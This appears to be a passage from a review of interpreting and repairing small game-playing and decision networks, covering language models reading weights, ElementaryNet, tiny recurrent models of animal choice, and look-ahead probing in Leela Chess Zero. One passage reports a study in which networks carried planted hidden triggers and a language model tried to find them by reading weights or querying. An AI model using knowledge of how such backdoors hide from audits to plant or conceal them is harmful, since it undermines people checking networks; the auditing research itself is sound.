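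In the second task, the language model had to give the whole state machine. A program compared its answer with the network on every opponent sequence of up to ten moves. In 62 of 66 replies the machine matched the network on every sequence, and in 61 it was the original machine, apart from the numbering of the states. Crayton had designed the task to catch answers that matched for three rounds and diverged later, but there were none. One of the four failed replies gave 36 states for a two-state machine. The other three seem to have run out of space before giving an answer.

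Crayton reports the correct number of states in only 55 replies, which is puzzling because a machine that matches the original's simplest form must have the same number of states as that form. The count may refer to the original machines before simplification, but the paper doesn't explain it.

The 66 replies cover only eight machines. Training failed to reproduce the two largest exactly, so a fair comparison of the three kinds of network uses the other six:

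| Origin of the weights | Six shared machines | Two largest machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compiled | 16 of 18 | 6 of 6 |
| Disguised | 18 of 18 | 4 of 6 |
| Trained | 18 of 18 | none available |

Disguising the weights did not affect how hard the smaller machines were to read. It may have made the two largest harder to read, but the only evidence for this is two failed replies.

### Could something simpler have done this?

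Simple statistics don't recover the strategy. Counting the active units in a compiled network gives the number of states, but grim and tit-for-tat both have two states. Crayton combined 22 summary statistics, including the number of active units and four measures of each group of weights, but these did not distinguish grim, tit-for-tat and a shuffled network.

Crayton's search recovered five of the eight machines with 16 queries, six with 64 and all eight with 256. Anyone who has the weights can also run the network on all 2,047 histories of up to ten moves almost instantly. The reading tasks therefore measure what a language model can do, and don't offer a better way to analyse networks this small.

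Crayton describes the first reading task as "simulation of a network from its parameters". This is plausible for compiled networks, since following grim in the design above means tracking which of five units is on. Ahmed found no sign that Claude Opus 5.5 traced computations through the middle of much larger image networks, and described its reading as "local arithmetic plus dataset priors". The two findings are compatible because Crayton's networks have only one hidden layer, so a few local calculations are enough to compute a compiled network's reply from the opponent's move.

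Trained networks are harder to simulate. If all 32 units are active, each update takes 1,024 multiplications between hidden units, and the fifteen histories together need about 15,000. Crayton's successful replies contained several thousand tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one), too few to write out all this arithmetic. The fifteen-move task didn't include trained networks, yet in the other task all 18 replies about them gave the right machine. Crayton may have found that only a few units mattered, or worked out a few moves and recognised a familiar strategy. Separate results for familiar and random machines would help to decide between these explanations, but the paper doesn't give them for trained networks.

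### Why the repair task is different

For the repair task, Crayton took a good policy network and changed its behavior in one place. The language model had to correct the weights and give the shortest sequence of opponent moves after which the altered network plays wrongly. The prompt didn't include the correct policy, but the model could calculate it from the description of the opponents.

| Outcome | Replies, out of 18 |
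| --- | --- |
| Restored optimal play | 4 |
| Located the fault | 5 |
| Did both | 2 |
| Did not make play worse | 15 |

According to the text, no reply repaired a network it had misdiagnosed, but the table's figures imply that two did. This is probably because more than one policy can be optimal. Crayton says that all four successful patches changed a single weight and reached a different optimal policy from the original. A reply aiming for a different policy could reasonably point to a different first mistake.

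The grim network above shows why reading a network isn't enough to repair it. Suppose a fault makes u₂C add to the score for cooperating instead of the score for defecting. With this one fault, the network plays tit-for-tat instead of grim, copying the opponent's last move.

Someone could recover that policy perfectly from the weights and see nothing wrong with it. Whether it is a mistake depends on the opponents. With the usual payoffs and δ = 0.9, grim earns 2.82 against an opponent who alternates between cooperation and defection, starting with cooperation, while tit-for-tat earns 2.43. Against suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies, grim earns 1.26 and tit-for-tat earns 2.37. The only hint in the weights is that the faulty network still stores whether the opponent has ever defected, although its moves no longer depend on that information.

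The language model has to recover the network's policy, calculate the best one, find where they differ, trace that difference to a hidden unit, and choose new weights. It did well at the first two steps when Crayton tested them separately. A model that combined them reliably should locate most of the faults, but DeepSeek missed 13 of 18, so it was already making errors before it had to choose a patch. The faulty networks may have been larger than those in the reading task, since Crayton allowed optimal policies with up to fifteen states.

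Crayton attributes most of the failures to patch size, because the fault changes two output weights and the median reply changed only one. But a one-weight patch works if it changes the right weight to a suitable value. Suppose u₂C has a weight of 10 into "cooperate" and 0 into "defect", and the network plays the action with the higher score. Setting the 10 to 0 produces a tie, but setting the 0 to 20 makes the network defect again, as grim should.

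The prompt's wording also affected the size of the patches. It originally described the network as "changed in one output", which may have suggested a single wrong weight. When Crayton reworded it to say that the network plays the wrong action in one state, the median patch grew to two weights, but the language model still repaired only 2 of 18.

These figures come from six instances with three attempts each. In three of the instances, the model gave the same unsuccessful one-weight patch on all three attempts, so the 18 replies aren't independent tests. Even if we treat them as independent, the 95 per cent interval for the repair rate runs from 9 to 45 per cent.

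### Repairs in other studies

Marasini and colleagues also found that all five of their language models scored lower on fixing networks than on reading them. DeepSeek v4-flash, an earlier relative of Crayton's model, scored 0.470 on reading and 0.187 on fixing. But many of the fixing tasks involved language models, so both the networks and the task were harder.

Repair goes much better when the prompt states the correct behaviour. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) trained small networks to decide which radiotherapy requests a physicist should review, and planted flaws through the training data. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the four rules the networks should follow but, as with DeepSeek, no tools. It found the flaw in 16 of 18 networks and repaired all 16, usually by changing about three parameters. Fifteen of those 16 flaws silenced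 a rule or shifted a threshold, and each of the fifteen was visible in individual hidden units.

The three remaining networks had hidden triggers, which made them ignore a missing structure when a volume fell within a narrow range. Opus 5.5 found one trigger by reading the weights, and a different one when it could only query the networks. In this small test, reading weights was no more reliable than querying for finding triggers.

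Nusrat and Nusrat also gave Opus 5.5 five networks without planted flaws. It cleared only two without being pushed for an answer, and its attempted repair of another made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. Crayton's prompt always said that the network had a fault, so the repair task couldn't reveal such false alarms.

Feedback may help too. Takehi and colleagues' model was given a failing control network's score and a recorded episode in its prompt, and it fixed the network so that it succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026), Opus 5.5 could run a faulty vision model up to 50 times. It repaired the model in 115 of the 124 runs where its diagnosis was correct and in none of the 13 where it was wrong. Most of these faults had a known inverse, such as flipping an image filter back, so identifying the fault largely determined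 the edit. In Crayton's study, only two of five correct diagnoses led to a repair.

In the same vision study, the agent repaired 33 of 48 models, and a script written afterwards by people who knew the types of fault repaired 30. Crayton used a weaker baseline, an evolutionary search that repaired one network in six after 10,000 evaluations. A script written for this type of fault could swap the two output weights of each hidden unit in turn and score the result. One of those 32 swaps should undo the fault, so 10,000 evaluations is a poor measure of how hard the repair is for an ordinary program.

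Planted faults can also leave clues that natural ones wouldn't. *Weight Space Programming for Vision Language Model Repair* (2026) describes a pattern that remains when someone rescales a row of weights and rounds it again, like the marks in a JPEG image saved twice. In Crayton's networks, a memory that no longer affects play could be a similar clue, because a network that learned a bad policy by itself might never have stored it.

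### Would the result hold for networks trained on reward?

The 18 correct answers on trained networks are the study's closest evidence of reading something a network had learned. But each of those networks learned by copying a small machine, and Crayton kept only the networks that copied it exactly. A network trained on reward has no machine to copy. It might keep a fading score of past defections, or respond differently after long histories that rarely occurred in training, and its shortest exact description might need hundreds of states.

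Selecting for exactness may also have favored readable networks. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes a method called MIPS that does this deliberately. It searches thousands of network designs for the simplest one with perfect accuracy, because simpler networks are easier to reverse-engineer. Crayton used one size of network throughout, so the selection was weaker, but the two machines that training couldn't reproduce were the largest.

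An exact match over ten moves also doesn't guarantee a match in longer games. The one-unit player with w = 0.99 copies grim for 70 rounds and then cooperates again. A network trained to imitate grim could do the same and still pass Crayton's checks. The language model's answer would then correctly describe the machine the network had learned from, but not everything the network does.

The study also leaves open what can be learned about opponents and payoffs from a network's weights. The networks in the reading tasks had never played for a reward, so their weights contained no record of either. In the writing and repair tasks, the prompt supplied both. Crayton's setup could test this by giving a language model an optimal network and asking which mixtures of opponents would make its policy optimal. A similar question about payoffs could only be answered with a range of payoff tables, since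 many tables make the same policy optimal.

Nobody appears to have published a replication or a critique of the study, and its code and replies are available only on request. A useful replication would train several networks on reward against known opponents, extract their strategies exactly with a program, and then ask more than one language model to read them.

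## Networks built so that they can be read

A designer can restrict a network before training so that some of its parts have a known meaning, whereas anyone reading an ordinary network has to interpret whatever weights training produced. The restriction may make the network play or predict less well, so judging its value requires a comparison with an unrestricted network.

### Predicting human play from a payoff matrix

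The repeated-game players in earlier sections don't receive the payoffs as input, which is one reason their weights reveal so little about them. GameNet does receive them. Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Deep Learning for Predicting Human Strategic Behavior*, designed it to take both players' payoffs in a game that people play only once, and to predict how often people choose each action. They illustrate the input with this game, in which the row player's payoff comes first:

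| | L | C | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T | 10, 10 | 3, 5 | 18, 8 |
| M | 5, 3 | 20, 20 | 0, 25 |
| B | 8, 18 | 25, 0 | 15, 15 |

Each hidden unit in GameNet holds a matrix of numbers. Some units multiply each incoming matrix by a single weight, add up the results and apply a ReLU. Others replace every entry with the largest value in its row or column. Changing the order of the actions therefore only changes the order of the predictions, and the same weights work for games of any size.

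GameNet has two parts, which follow a theory of how people reason. "Level-0" players choose without forming beliefs about the opponent. Higher-level players predict what lower-level players will do and respond to that prediction, though not perfectly. They choose action a with a probability proportional to

exp(λ · u(a)),

where u(a) is the payoff they expect from a, and λ determines how sensitive they are to differences in payoff. This is called a quantal best response. With λ = 1, an action worth 18 is about 20 times as likely as one worth 15.

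Hartford and colleagues intended the first part of GameNet, the feature layers, to represent level-0 players. But GameNet predicted best when they removed the strategic part. Either people don't reason about their opponents, or the feature layers were already modeling that reasoning.

### A proof that supplies the weights

d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2026), in *ElementaryNet*, proved that the feature layers can reason about an opponent by writing down weights that do it. Their construction predicts that the opponent will choose the action with the highest possible payoff, then computes a quantal best response to that action. In the game above, it works like this:

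1. Find the column player's highest payoff in each column: 18, 20 and 25.
2. Subtract the largest of these from each, which gives −7, −5 and 0.
3. Divide by 2, the smallest gap between payoffs in this game, add 1 and apply a ReLU. The results are 0, 0 and 1, so the 1 marks R as the predicted move.
4. Add 25 to the row player's payoffs in the marked column, subtract 25 from all the row player's payoffs, and apply a ReLU. Only the payoffs in column R survive: 18, 0 and 15.
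5. Add up each row and apply the quantal response with λ = 1. The network predicts T about 95 per cent of the time and B about 5 per cent.

The network predicts T because T is the best reply to R. A row player who looked only for the highest personal payoff would choose B, hoping for 25. The network's calculation uses only operations that the feature layers already have, and it fits into three hidden layers.

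The proof shows only what the feature layers can compute, so it leaves open what they learn. In d'Eon and colleagues' experiments, the versions of GameNet that predicted best had only one hidden layer. Some indirect evidence suggests that trained feature layers imitate strategic reasoning. In an earlier version of the paper, also titled *ElementaryNet* (d'Eon, Murad and colleagues, 2025), feature layers with two hidden layers predicted about as well on their own as a hand-built model that includes strategic reasoning.

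### One number for each outcome

ElementaryNet prevents this by discarding information at the start. It replaces the two payoffs of each outcome, x for the player and y for the opponent, with a single number called a potential:

φ = θₓx + θᵧy.

Training sets the two coefficients. The later layers can be as complicated as the designer likes, but they receive only the potentials.

If both coefficients are 1, the potential is the sum of the two players' payoffs. Swapping the players' payoffs in every cell would leave each sum unchanged, so ElementaryNet would have to make the same prediction for the row player. GameNet's construction would make a different prediction, because in the swapped game the column player's highest payoff is in column C, and the row player's best reply to C is M instead of T.

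The same problem affects every linear potential. If one coefficient is zero, the network doesn't use one player's payoffs. If neither is zero, a change in the opponent's payoff can cancel the effect on φ of any change in the player's own payoff. The network then can't distinguish an action that is disastrous for the player from one that isn't. d'Eon and colleagues show that an ElementaryNet that responds to the opponent's payoffs can always be made to give some minimum probability to a dominated action, one that is worse whatever the opponent does. A quantal best response would make that probability as small as you like if the loss were large enough.

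This guarantee depends on payoffs having no upper limit. If every payoff were a whole number from 0 to 99, the potential 100x + y would preserve both payoffs, and a sufficiently flexible second stage could recover them. The trained networks predicted very badly without a separate strategic part, so they don't seem to have learned such an encoding.

### What the restriction cost, and what it revealed

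d'Eon and colleagues compared the networks on 26,553 choices that people made in 366 games, drawn from twelve experiments. They tested each network on games it had not seen in training, and repeated the whole procedure with 50 random divisions of the games. The baseline in their comparisons has level-0 players who choose at random, plus a standard strategic part.

| Version of ElementaryNet | How well it predicted |
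| --- | --- |
| One learned potential, with a strategic part | No detectable difference from the best GameNet |
| Learned potential, no strategic part | Worse than the baseline |
| Player's own payoffs only, with a strategic part | Close to the baseline |
| Four fixed potentials, with a strategic part | Much better than own payoffs only, but worse than one learned potential |

The restriction therefore did not measurably reduce accuracy. The second row also resolves the puzzle about GameNet. Once the level-0 part could no longer reason about opponents, removing the strategic part made predictions much worse, so people's choices do reflect some reasoning about opponents.

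The result in the fourth row is less certain. The fixed potentials were the player's payoff, the opponent's payoff, their sum and their difference. In the 2025 version, which used different network sizes and several learned potentials, D'Eon and colleagues found that fixed potentials did about as well as learned ones.

The strategic part has parameters that give the share of players at each level. The fitted share of level-0 players was over 70 per cent with ElementaryNet, compared with 33 per cent for the baseline. d'Eon and colleagues conclude that most people in the data probably used a fairly rich form of non-strategic reasoning, which the baseline had misclassified as imperfect strategic reasoning. But the estimate more than doubled for the same choices because the researchers changed the definition of a level-0 player, which is a reason to interpret such parameters cautiously.

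d'Eon and colleagues acknowledge that the layers that turn potentials into predictions are still black boxes. Also, ElementaryNet models people's choices and doesn't play for rewards itself, so its readable parts describe the human players only as well as the model fits their choices.

### A memory that fits in one diagram

ElementaryNet doesn't need a memory, because people play each of its games only once. For repeated choices, a designer can limit a recurrent network to a few units. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, fitted networks with as few as one to four units to the choices of monkeys, rats, mice and people. The six tasks had rewards but no opponent. In the simplest one, monkeys chose between two actions that were rewarded 70 and 30 per cent of the time, and the probabilities swapped without warning.

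A one-unit network's memory is a single number, which the researchers express as a preference,

L = log(probability of the first action / probability of the second action).

A positive L means the network favours the first action, and zero means it favours neither. Each round has four possible outcomes, since either action may or may not earn a reward. The researchers plot the change in L against its current value for each outcome, and the four curves completely describe the network's behaviour.

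Two simple learners show how to read such a diagram. The first is a value learner, which moves its estimate 30 per cent of the way towards each new result. The second is a Bayesian learner, which calculates the probability that the first action is currently better, assuming a 5 per cent chance of a swap each round. Both are scaled so that L stays between −3 and 3. The table shows how L changes after the learner tries the first action.

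| Learner and result | From L = −2.4 | From L = 0 | From L = 2.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value learner, reward | +1.62 | +0.90 | +0.18 |
| Value learner, no reward | +0.72 | 0 | −0.72 |
| Bayesian learner, reward | +0.81 | +1.08 | +0.05 |
| Bayesian learner, no reward | −0.05 | −1.08 | −0.81 |

When the first action earns nothing, the value learner moves towards indifference, whichever action it preferred. The Bayesian learner treats the failure as evidence for the second action, so if it was indifferent, it now prefers that action. The value learner changes most after an unexpected reward from an action it disfavoured, while the Bayesian learner changes most when it is undecided.

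The one-unit network fitted to a monkey mostly resembled the value learner. Failures moved it towards indifference, and unexpected rewards caused large changes. But its curves bent where the value learner's are straight, which means its learning rate depended on its current preference. None of the standard models that Ji-An and colleagues tested had this feature.

### Two memory variables

With two units, the diagram is two-dimensional. The horizontal axis shows one action's value, the vertical axis shows the other's, and each arrow shows where the network's state moves next. Each of the four results has its own diagram. In an ordinary value learner, every arrow runs parallel to an axis because only the chosen action's value changes.

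In the two-unit network fitted to a monkey, the arrows after a failure led to the diagonal, where the two values are equal. The chosen action's value had drifted towards the other action's value instead of towards zero. Ji-An and colleagues wrote this as

Q(chosen) ← Q(chosen) + α₀ · [Q(other) − Q(chosen)],

where Q is an action's value and α₀ is the rate of drift. Suppose the chosen action is worth 0.8, the other is worth 0.2 and α₀ is 0.5.

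| Failures in a row | Value drifts to the other's | Value drifts to zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.275 | 0.10 |

Under the usual rule, the chosen action is worth less than the alternative after three failures, so the animal should start to prefer the alternative. Under the rule found in the network, failures alone can make the animal indifferent but can never make it prefer the alternative. When the researchers built this rule into an ordinary value-learning model, the model predicted the monkey's choices better than versions with drift to zero, and nearly as well as the two-unit network. This is a good test of the reading because the hand-written rule works without the network.

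In two of the three animal tasks, the best networks had two units, and in the third they had four. Larger networks did no better. But a tiny network needed 500 to 3,000 choices per animal before it outperformed the standard models. For one mouse, the researchers reduced this to 350 by first training a large network on all the animals and then training the small network to match the large network's probabilities. Networks with 5 to 20 units predicted people's choices best. That is too many units for a simple map, but networks with two to four units still outperformed standard models with the same number of memory variables.

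In these experiments, the diagram describes a network that imitates an animal. Ji-An and colleagues also applied the method to a network that had learned to earn rewards itself, so that diagram described the decision-maker directly. Earlier researchers had interpreted this network's behaviour as planning with a model of the task, but its diagram looked much more like a Bayesian learner's, with small deviations that depended on the order of past events.

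### Monkeys playing matching pennies

Limiting the number of units doesn't guarantee that each unit stores something separate, as the two-unit Pavlov network showed. Miller, Eckstein and colleagues, in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, encourage separation through the training loss. Each memory variable has its own small update network, and everything that enters it passes through a noisy channel. So does the variable itself on its way from one round to the next. The loss is

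prediction error + β · (cost of information passing through the channels),

where β sets the balance between accuracy and simplicity. A channel that transmits only noise costs nothing, so training closes any channel that doesn't improve predictions enough to offset its cost.

Miller and colleagues tested this on a simulated learner with two stored values. The network had five memory variables, but after training on 1,000 sessions of 500 choices each, it used only two. Each of these changed only after the learner chose one particular action, as the learner's own values did. The restricted network also fitted data from rats choosing between two rewarded actions about as well as an unconstrained network did, so the restriction again reduced accuracy only slightly.

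Liu, Miller and Seo (2024), in *Discovering cognitive models in a competitive mixed-strategy game*, applied the method to three monkeys playing matching pennies. The monkeys earned juice when their choice matched that of a computer, which looked for patterns in their play and exploited them. For one monkey, the network used four memory variables:

| Variable | What changes it | Speed | Likely meaning |
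| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The monkey's choice | Slow | The side the monkey has favoured |
| 2 | The monkey's choice and the reward together | Slow | The side the computer has favoured |
| 3 | The monkey's choice | Fast | The current run of repeated choices |
| 4 | Variable 3 and the last reward | Fast | A tendency to switch after a run, especially after a loss |

The second variable is a simple opponent model. The network's inputs are the monkey's choice and reward, so it has to infer the computer's choice. A rewarded left choice and an unrewarded right choice both mean that the computer chose left, and both push the variable in the same direction.

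All four variables follow the rule

new value = (1 − α) · old value + α · target,

where α is the learning rate and the target depends on what just happened. Take a variable that records the monkey's choices, with a target of 1 for left and −1 for right. After three left choices, it reaches 0.27 if α is 0.1 and 0.88 if α is 0.5. One right choice then lowers the slow version to 0.14 and the fast one to −0.06. The slow variable therefore keeps a long-term habit, while the fast one almost resets when the monkey switches. Variable 3 behaves like the fast version.

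Liu and colleagues suggest that the monkey combined slow habits, which take little effort, with quick corrections that made those habits harder to exploit. The restricted network reproduced the monkeys' patterns of play better than a standard learning model. But the detailed reading covers one animal, and the researchers had not yet tested it by changing individual variables. A later paper, *Disentangling Interpretable Cognitive Variables That Support Human Generalization*, extends the method to people solving a more complex task with hidden structure.

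The same approach could help with artificial players in two ways. A researcher could fit a restricted network to an ordinary player's recorded moves, though that network would only approximate the player. Or the researcher could add the information cost to the player's own training, so that the variables would be part of the player itself.

### Replacing the network with a tree or program

A decision tree can also choose moves, using questions such as "did the opponent defect last round?". VIPER, a method from 2018, trains a tree to imitate a neural network. The tree plays games, and VIPER adds each position the tree reaches to the training data, labeled with the move the network would have made. Recorded games alone aren't enough, because a tree that makes a mistake may reach positions that never came up in them.

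VIPER also gives more weight to positions where a mistake lowers the value of the match more. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with δ = 0.9, defecting once against a cooperative tit-for-tat player and then returning to cooperation lowers that value from 3.00 to 2.93. Against grim, a single defection lowers it to at most 1.40. VIPER would give the position against grim about 23 times as much weight, so a small tree would use its few splits to avoid the worse mistake.

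If the tree then replaces the network, a reader can see the player's strategy by reading the tree. If the network keeps playing, the tree only approximates its strategy and could miss a rare trigger, just as the extracted state machines discussed earlier could.

A designer can also skip the network and train a readable player directly. In Harper and colleagues' tournament, the trained 16-state machine scored slightly higher than the five-unit network when there was no noise and slightly lower when there was. Using the more readable player therefore seems to have made little difference to the score there, although a machine with 16 states still takes some effort to understand.

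Programs can express repeated steps and general conditions more compactly than trees. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (Krishnan, Potts and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learned two kinds of program. The first kind is a set of logical rules for chess, built from conditions such as "this piece attacks that square". A fork, for example, is a move after which one piece attacks two others. The system learned its rules from 1,297 moves by beginners playing online, and the researchers tested them on 100 more. The rules' moves were closer to the beginners' moves than random moves were, as judged by the chess engine Stockfish. That is a low standard, and each rule applies only where its conditions hold, so the rules only partially approximate human play.

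The second kind of program controls an agent in a small grid world called Karel, using commands such as "move" and "turn left" together with loops and conditions. A transformer writes the program, but the program then runs without it, so the code that people can read is also what chooses the agent's actions. Krishnan and colleagues compared their method with LEAPS, an earlier system that also searches for programs, using a score with a maximum of 1.1.

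| Task | LEAPS | Transformer | Programs tried by LEAPS | Programs tried by transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean house | 0.16 | 0.23 | 3,627 | 59 |
| Four corners | 0.35 | 0.35 | 9,872 | 55 |
| Harvester | 0.61 | 0.66 | 11,708 | 28 |
| Random maze | 0.97 | 1.00 | 295 | 63 |
| Stair climber | 0.74 | 1.10 | 298 | 49 |
| Top off | 0.80 | 0.66 | 30,278 | 63 |

After training on 50,000 existing programs, the transformer found equal or better programs in five of the six tasks and tried far fewer of them. Since both systems produce programs, the results don't show how much performance a designer gives up by using a program instead of an ordinary network. The researchers didn't test whether people understood the programs or played better after reading them, and they leave both questions to future work.

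### Forcing weights to zero

A network can also become easier to read if most of its weights are zero, because each unit then depends on only a few others. One common way to encourage this is to add a penalty to the training loss,

λ · Σ|w|,

which is λ times the total size of the weights. (This λ is unrelated to the one in the quantal response.) The penalty pushes every weight towards zero, and only weights that reduce the error enough can resist it.

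The penalty also removes some of the ambiguity described earlier, in which rescaling a ReLU unit changes its weights but not the player's moves. The one-unit player has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 10. Multiplying the first by c and dividing the second by c leaves every move unchanged but changes the sum of the weights to c + 10/c. The sum is smallest when c is √10, which makes both weights about 3.16 and lowers the sum from 11 to about 6.3. A reader could then compare the sizes of weights more meaningfully, though the order of the units would still be arbitrary.

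Ji-An and colleagues and d'Eon and colleagues both used this penalty to guard against overfitting. They chose its strength by how well the networks predicted new data, so their results don't show how much worse networks perform when nearly all their weights are forced to zero. The Breakout networks that language models wrote had mostly zero weights and were easy to translate into programs, but they began as short sets of rules. A penalty doesn't guarantee that training will find such rules.

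A strong penalty can also change the policy. Suppose the one-unit player with w = 0.6 trains against opponents who rarely defect. This weight then affects few of its moves, and the penalty may reduce it to zero. The network would then be easier to read, but it would play tit-for-tat, punishing a defection for one round instead of two.

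## Whether the methods work on larger systems

The most closely studied version of the network in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, has 109 million weights, about 90,000 times as many as Crayton's repeated-game players have. Nobody designed it to be readable, and chess has too many positions for anyone to check its move in every one. Language models are larger still, and they receive text instead of a board. Researchers have nevertheless used probes and interventions on both kinds of network, and have asked one language model to audit the weights of another.

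### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela normally chooses its moves by searching through many sequences of moves, using its network to guide which ones to try and to estimate who is winning. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues removed the search and tested whether the network alone represents future moves.

The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each with one winning move and a recorded best line of play. They discarded the puzzles that a weaker version of Leela could solve, because simple rules of thumb might be enough for those. They also discarded the ones Leela got wrong, since nobody would know which line to look for inside the network. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

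In one chess position, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. Jenner and colleagues count both players' moves, so the rook move is the third. Leela's network keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. If the network represents the rook move when choosing its first move, its activations for h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move, even though no piece lands on h4 until the third move.

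The researchers tested this with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. For each puzzle, a program looked for a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original board, replacing one square's activations at one layer with those from the altered board, and measured the effect on the log-odds of the correct move, log(p/(1 − p)).

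The attention heads carry information between squares. One head often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Other heads link squares according to how one type of piece moves, such as squares a knight's move apart.

| Test | Result | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patch the third move's square at layer 10 | Log-odds fall by 1.88 on average | 0.55 for the most influential other square |
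| Cut one head's link from the third move's square to the first's | Log-odds fall by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles | Cutting the head's other 4,095 links together does much less |
| Block information leaving the third move's square in heads for that piece | Log-odds fall by at least 1.5 in 60% of longer puzzles | Little effect in heads for other pieces, or on a random square |
| Train a probe to predict the third move's square | 92% accuracy | 15% on an untrained network |

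A fall of 1.88 would take a probability of 50 per cent down to 13 per cent. The "most influential other square" excludes the square that differed between the two boards and the first move's own square, since both are expected to matter. The matching-pennies study had no such controls, so the evidence here is stronger.

The puzzles are unusual, though. In 83 per cent of them, compared with 47 per cent of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often to take a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in puzzles without this pattern. Jenner and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't describe precisely how the network looks ahead, so their account is much less complete than the one for the Sokoban network.

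*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer lines. Probes recovered some information about the seventh move, though with low accuracy. The attention head that links the third move to the first also links the fifth move to the first. It responds most strongly when two consecutive moves land on the same square and the next move lands elsewhere, wherever in the line this happens. This suggests that one mechanism works at several distances.

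Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play per position. Cruz used 609 puzzles with two good first moves, where the network chose each move with a probability of about one half. Disrupting the third move's square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, as one would expect if the network compares the two lines.

The evidence that the network uses the opponent's replies is weaker. Probes could decode these replies, but patching their squares had no significant direct effect on the network's move. Jenner and colleagues suggest this may be because the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles. Cruz says the experiments can't settle whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

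### Correct look-ahead, wrong move

A network can represent the right line of play and still choose the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, used the logit lens to see which move Leela's network would favour at each layer. This technique skips the later layers and sends the activations straight to the output.

An intermediate layer solved 8,648 difficult puzzles that the final output got wrong. In 97 per cent of these, the network's estimate of who was winning was more favourable after the correct move than after the move it chose. The look-ahead tests gave results similar to the earlier ones. A probe identified the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on puzzles the network solved.

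Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was outweighing the network's look-ahead. Most of the correct moves were checks or captures, but the network played a quiet move in 68 per cent of cases. To test this, they calculated a direction in the activations that weakens the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and shifted the activations along it at layer 13. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

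The edit may do more than remove an obstacle. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the edited network solved 519 that the original had failed, but missed 129 that the original had solved. It solved 62.4 per cent of the failed puzzles that an earlier layer had solved, but also 34.4 per cent of those that no layer had solved. These figures imply that nearly half of the 519 had no earlier solution to recover. The edit probably also makes the network play more boldly in general, which helps because so many puzzles require a sacrifice.

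Even so, a researcher who found the look-ahead mechanism and assumed that it determines Leela's move would predict the wrong move in every one of these puzzles. Leela's mistakes don't come from its training objective. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, it devoted an average of 93.1 per cent of its effort to the correct move. Such positions probably never came up in training.

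### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A probe can find only the concepts that a researcher has thought to label. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself, may use concepts that no chess player has named. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such concepts in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). Their later paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes a method that uses convex optimisation to find directions in AlphaZero's activations that represent new concepts. Convex optimisation finds the best solution that satisfies a set of constraints, for problems where any solution at least as good as all those near it is also the best overall.

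The researchers then showed four grandmasters positions that illustrate the concepts, and the grandmasters got better at solving such positions. It is unusual to test an interpretation by whether a person can use it. But four players are a small sample, and strong players might improve at almost any kind of position after studying examples. A comparison with players who studied ordinary positions for the same length of time would show whether the improvement came from the concepts or from studying in general.

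The grandmasters could learn to recognise when a certain kind of move is good without knowing anything about the network's weights, so success also wouldn't mean that they understood how AlphaZero computes its moves.

### Language models and the word "cooperate"

Each of Leela's inputs has a fixed meaning, but a language model receives the rules, payoffs and history of a game as text, so its moves may depend on the wording. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had four language models play 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of themselves. When prompted only for a move, the three larger models cooperated in every round, while Llama-3-8B defected in nearly every round.

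The researchers then examined Llama-3-8B, using 100 prompts with invented histories. A probe decoded the opponent's history with an accuracy of 1.000 at every layer. But in each history the opponent had made the same move every time, so the probe could tell the two conditions apart just by detecting which word was repeated. A much harder test would be to distinguish opponents who cooperate equally often but for different reasons, such as a tit-for-tat player and one who chooses by coin toss.

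The signal for the equilibrium action that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos withdrew had come from pooling data from two versions of their code.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's main evidence comes from the logit lens. In Llama-3-8B, the first 24 layers favour defection. The probability of cooperating then rises to 0.952 near the end and falls to 0.393 at the last layer. They call the late rise a "cooperative override". The two largest models also show it, but with a smaller drop afterwards.

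| Model | Late peak | Final probability of cooperating | Distance from equilibrium when reasoning step by step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.952 | 0.393 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.970 | 0.589 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.970 | 0.821 | 0.00 |

A distance of 0 means that the models defected in every round, and 2 means that they always cooperated. The paper's own figures contradict its claim that the final probabilities put the models in the same order as their behaviour when they reason step by step. Llama-3-70B has the highest final probability of cooperating, but it almost always defected when it reasoned step by step. The paper describes the model's distance of 0.00 as full cooperation, when it means the opposite.

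The word "circuit" also overstates what is known, because nobody has identified its parts. Removing the five attention heads that attended most to the opponent's past moves changed the probability of cooperating by only 0.041.

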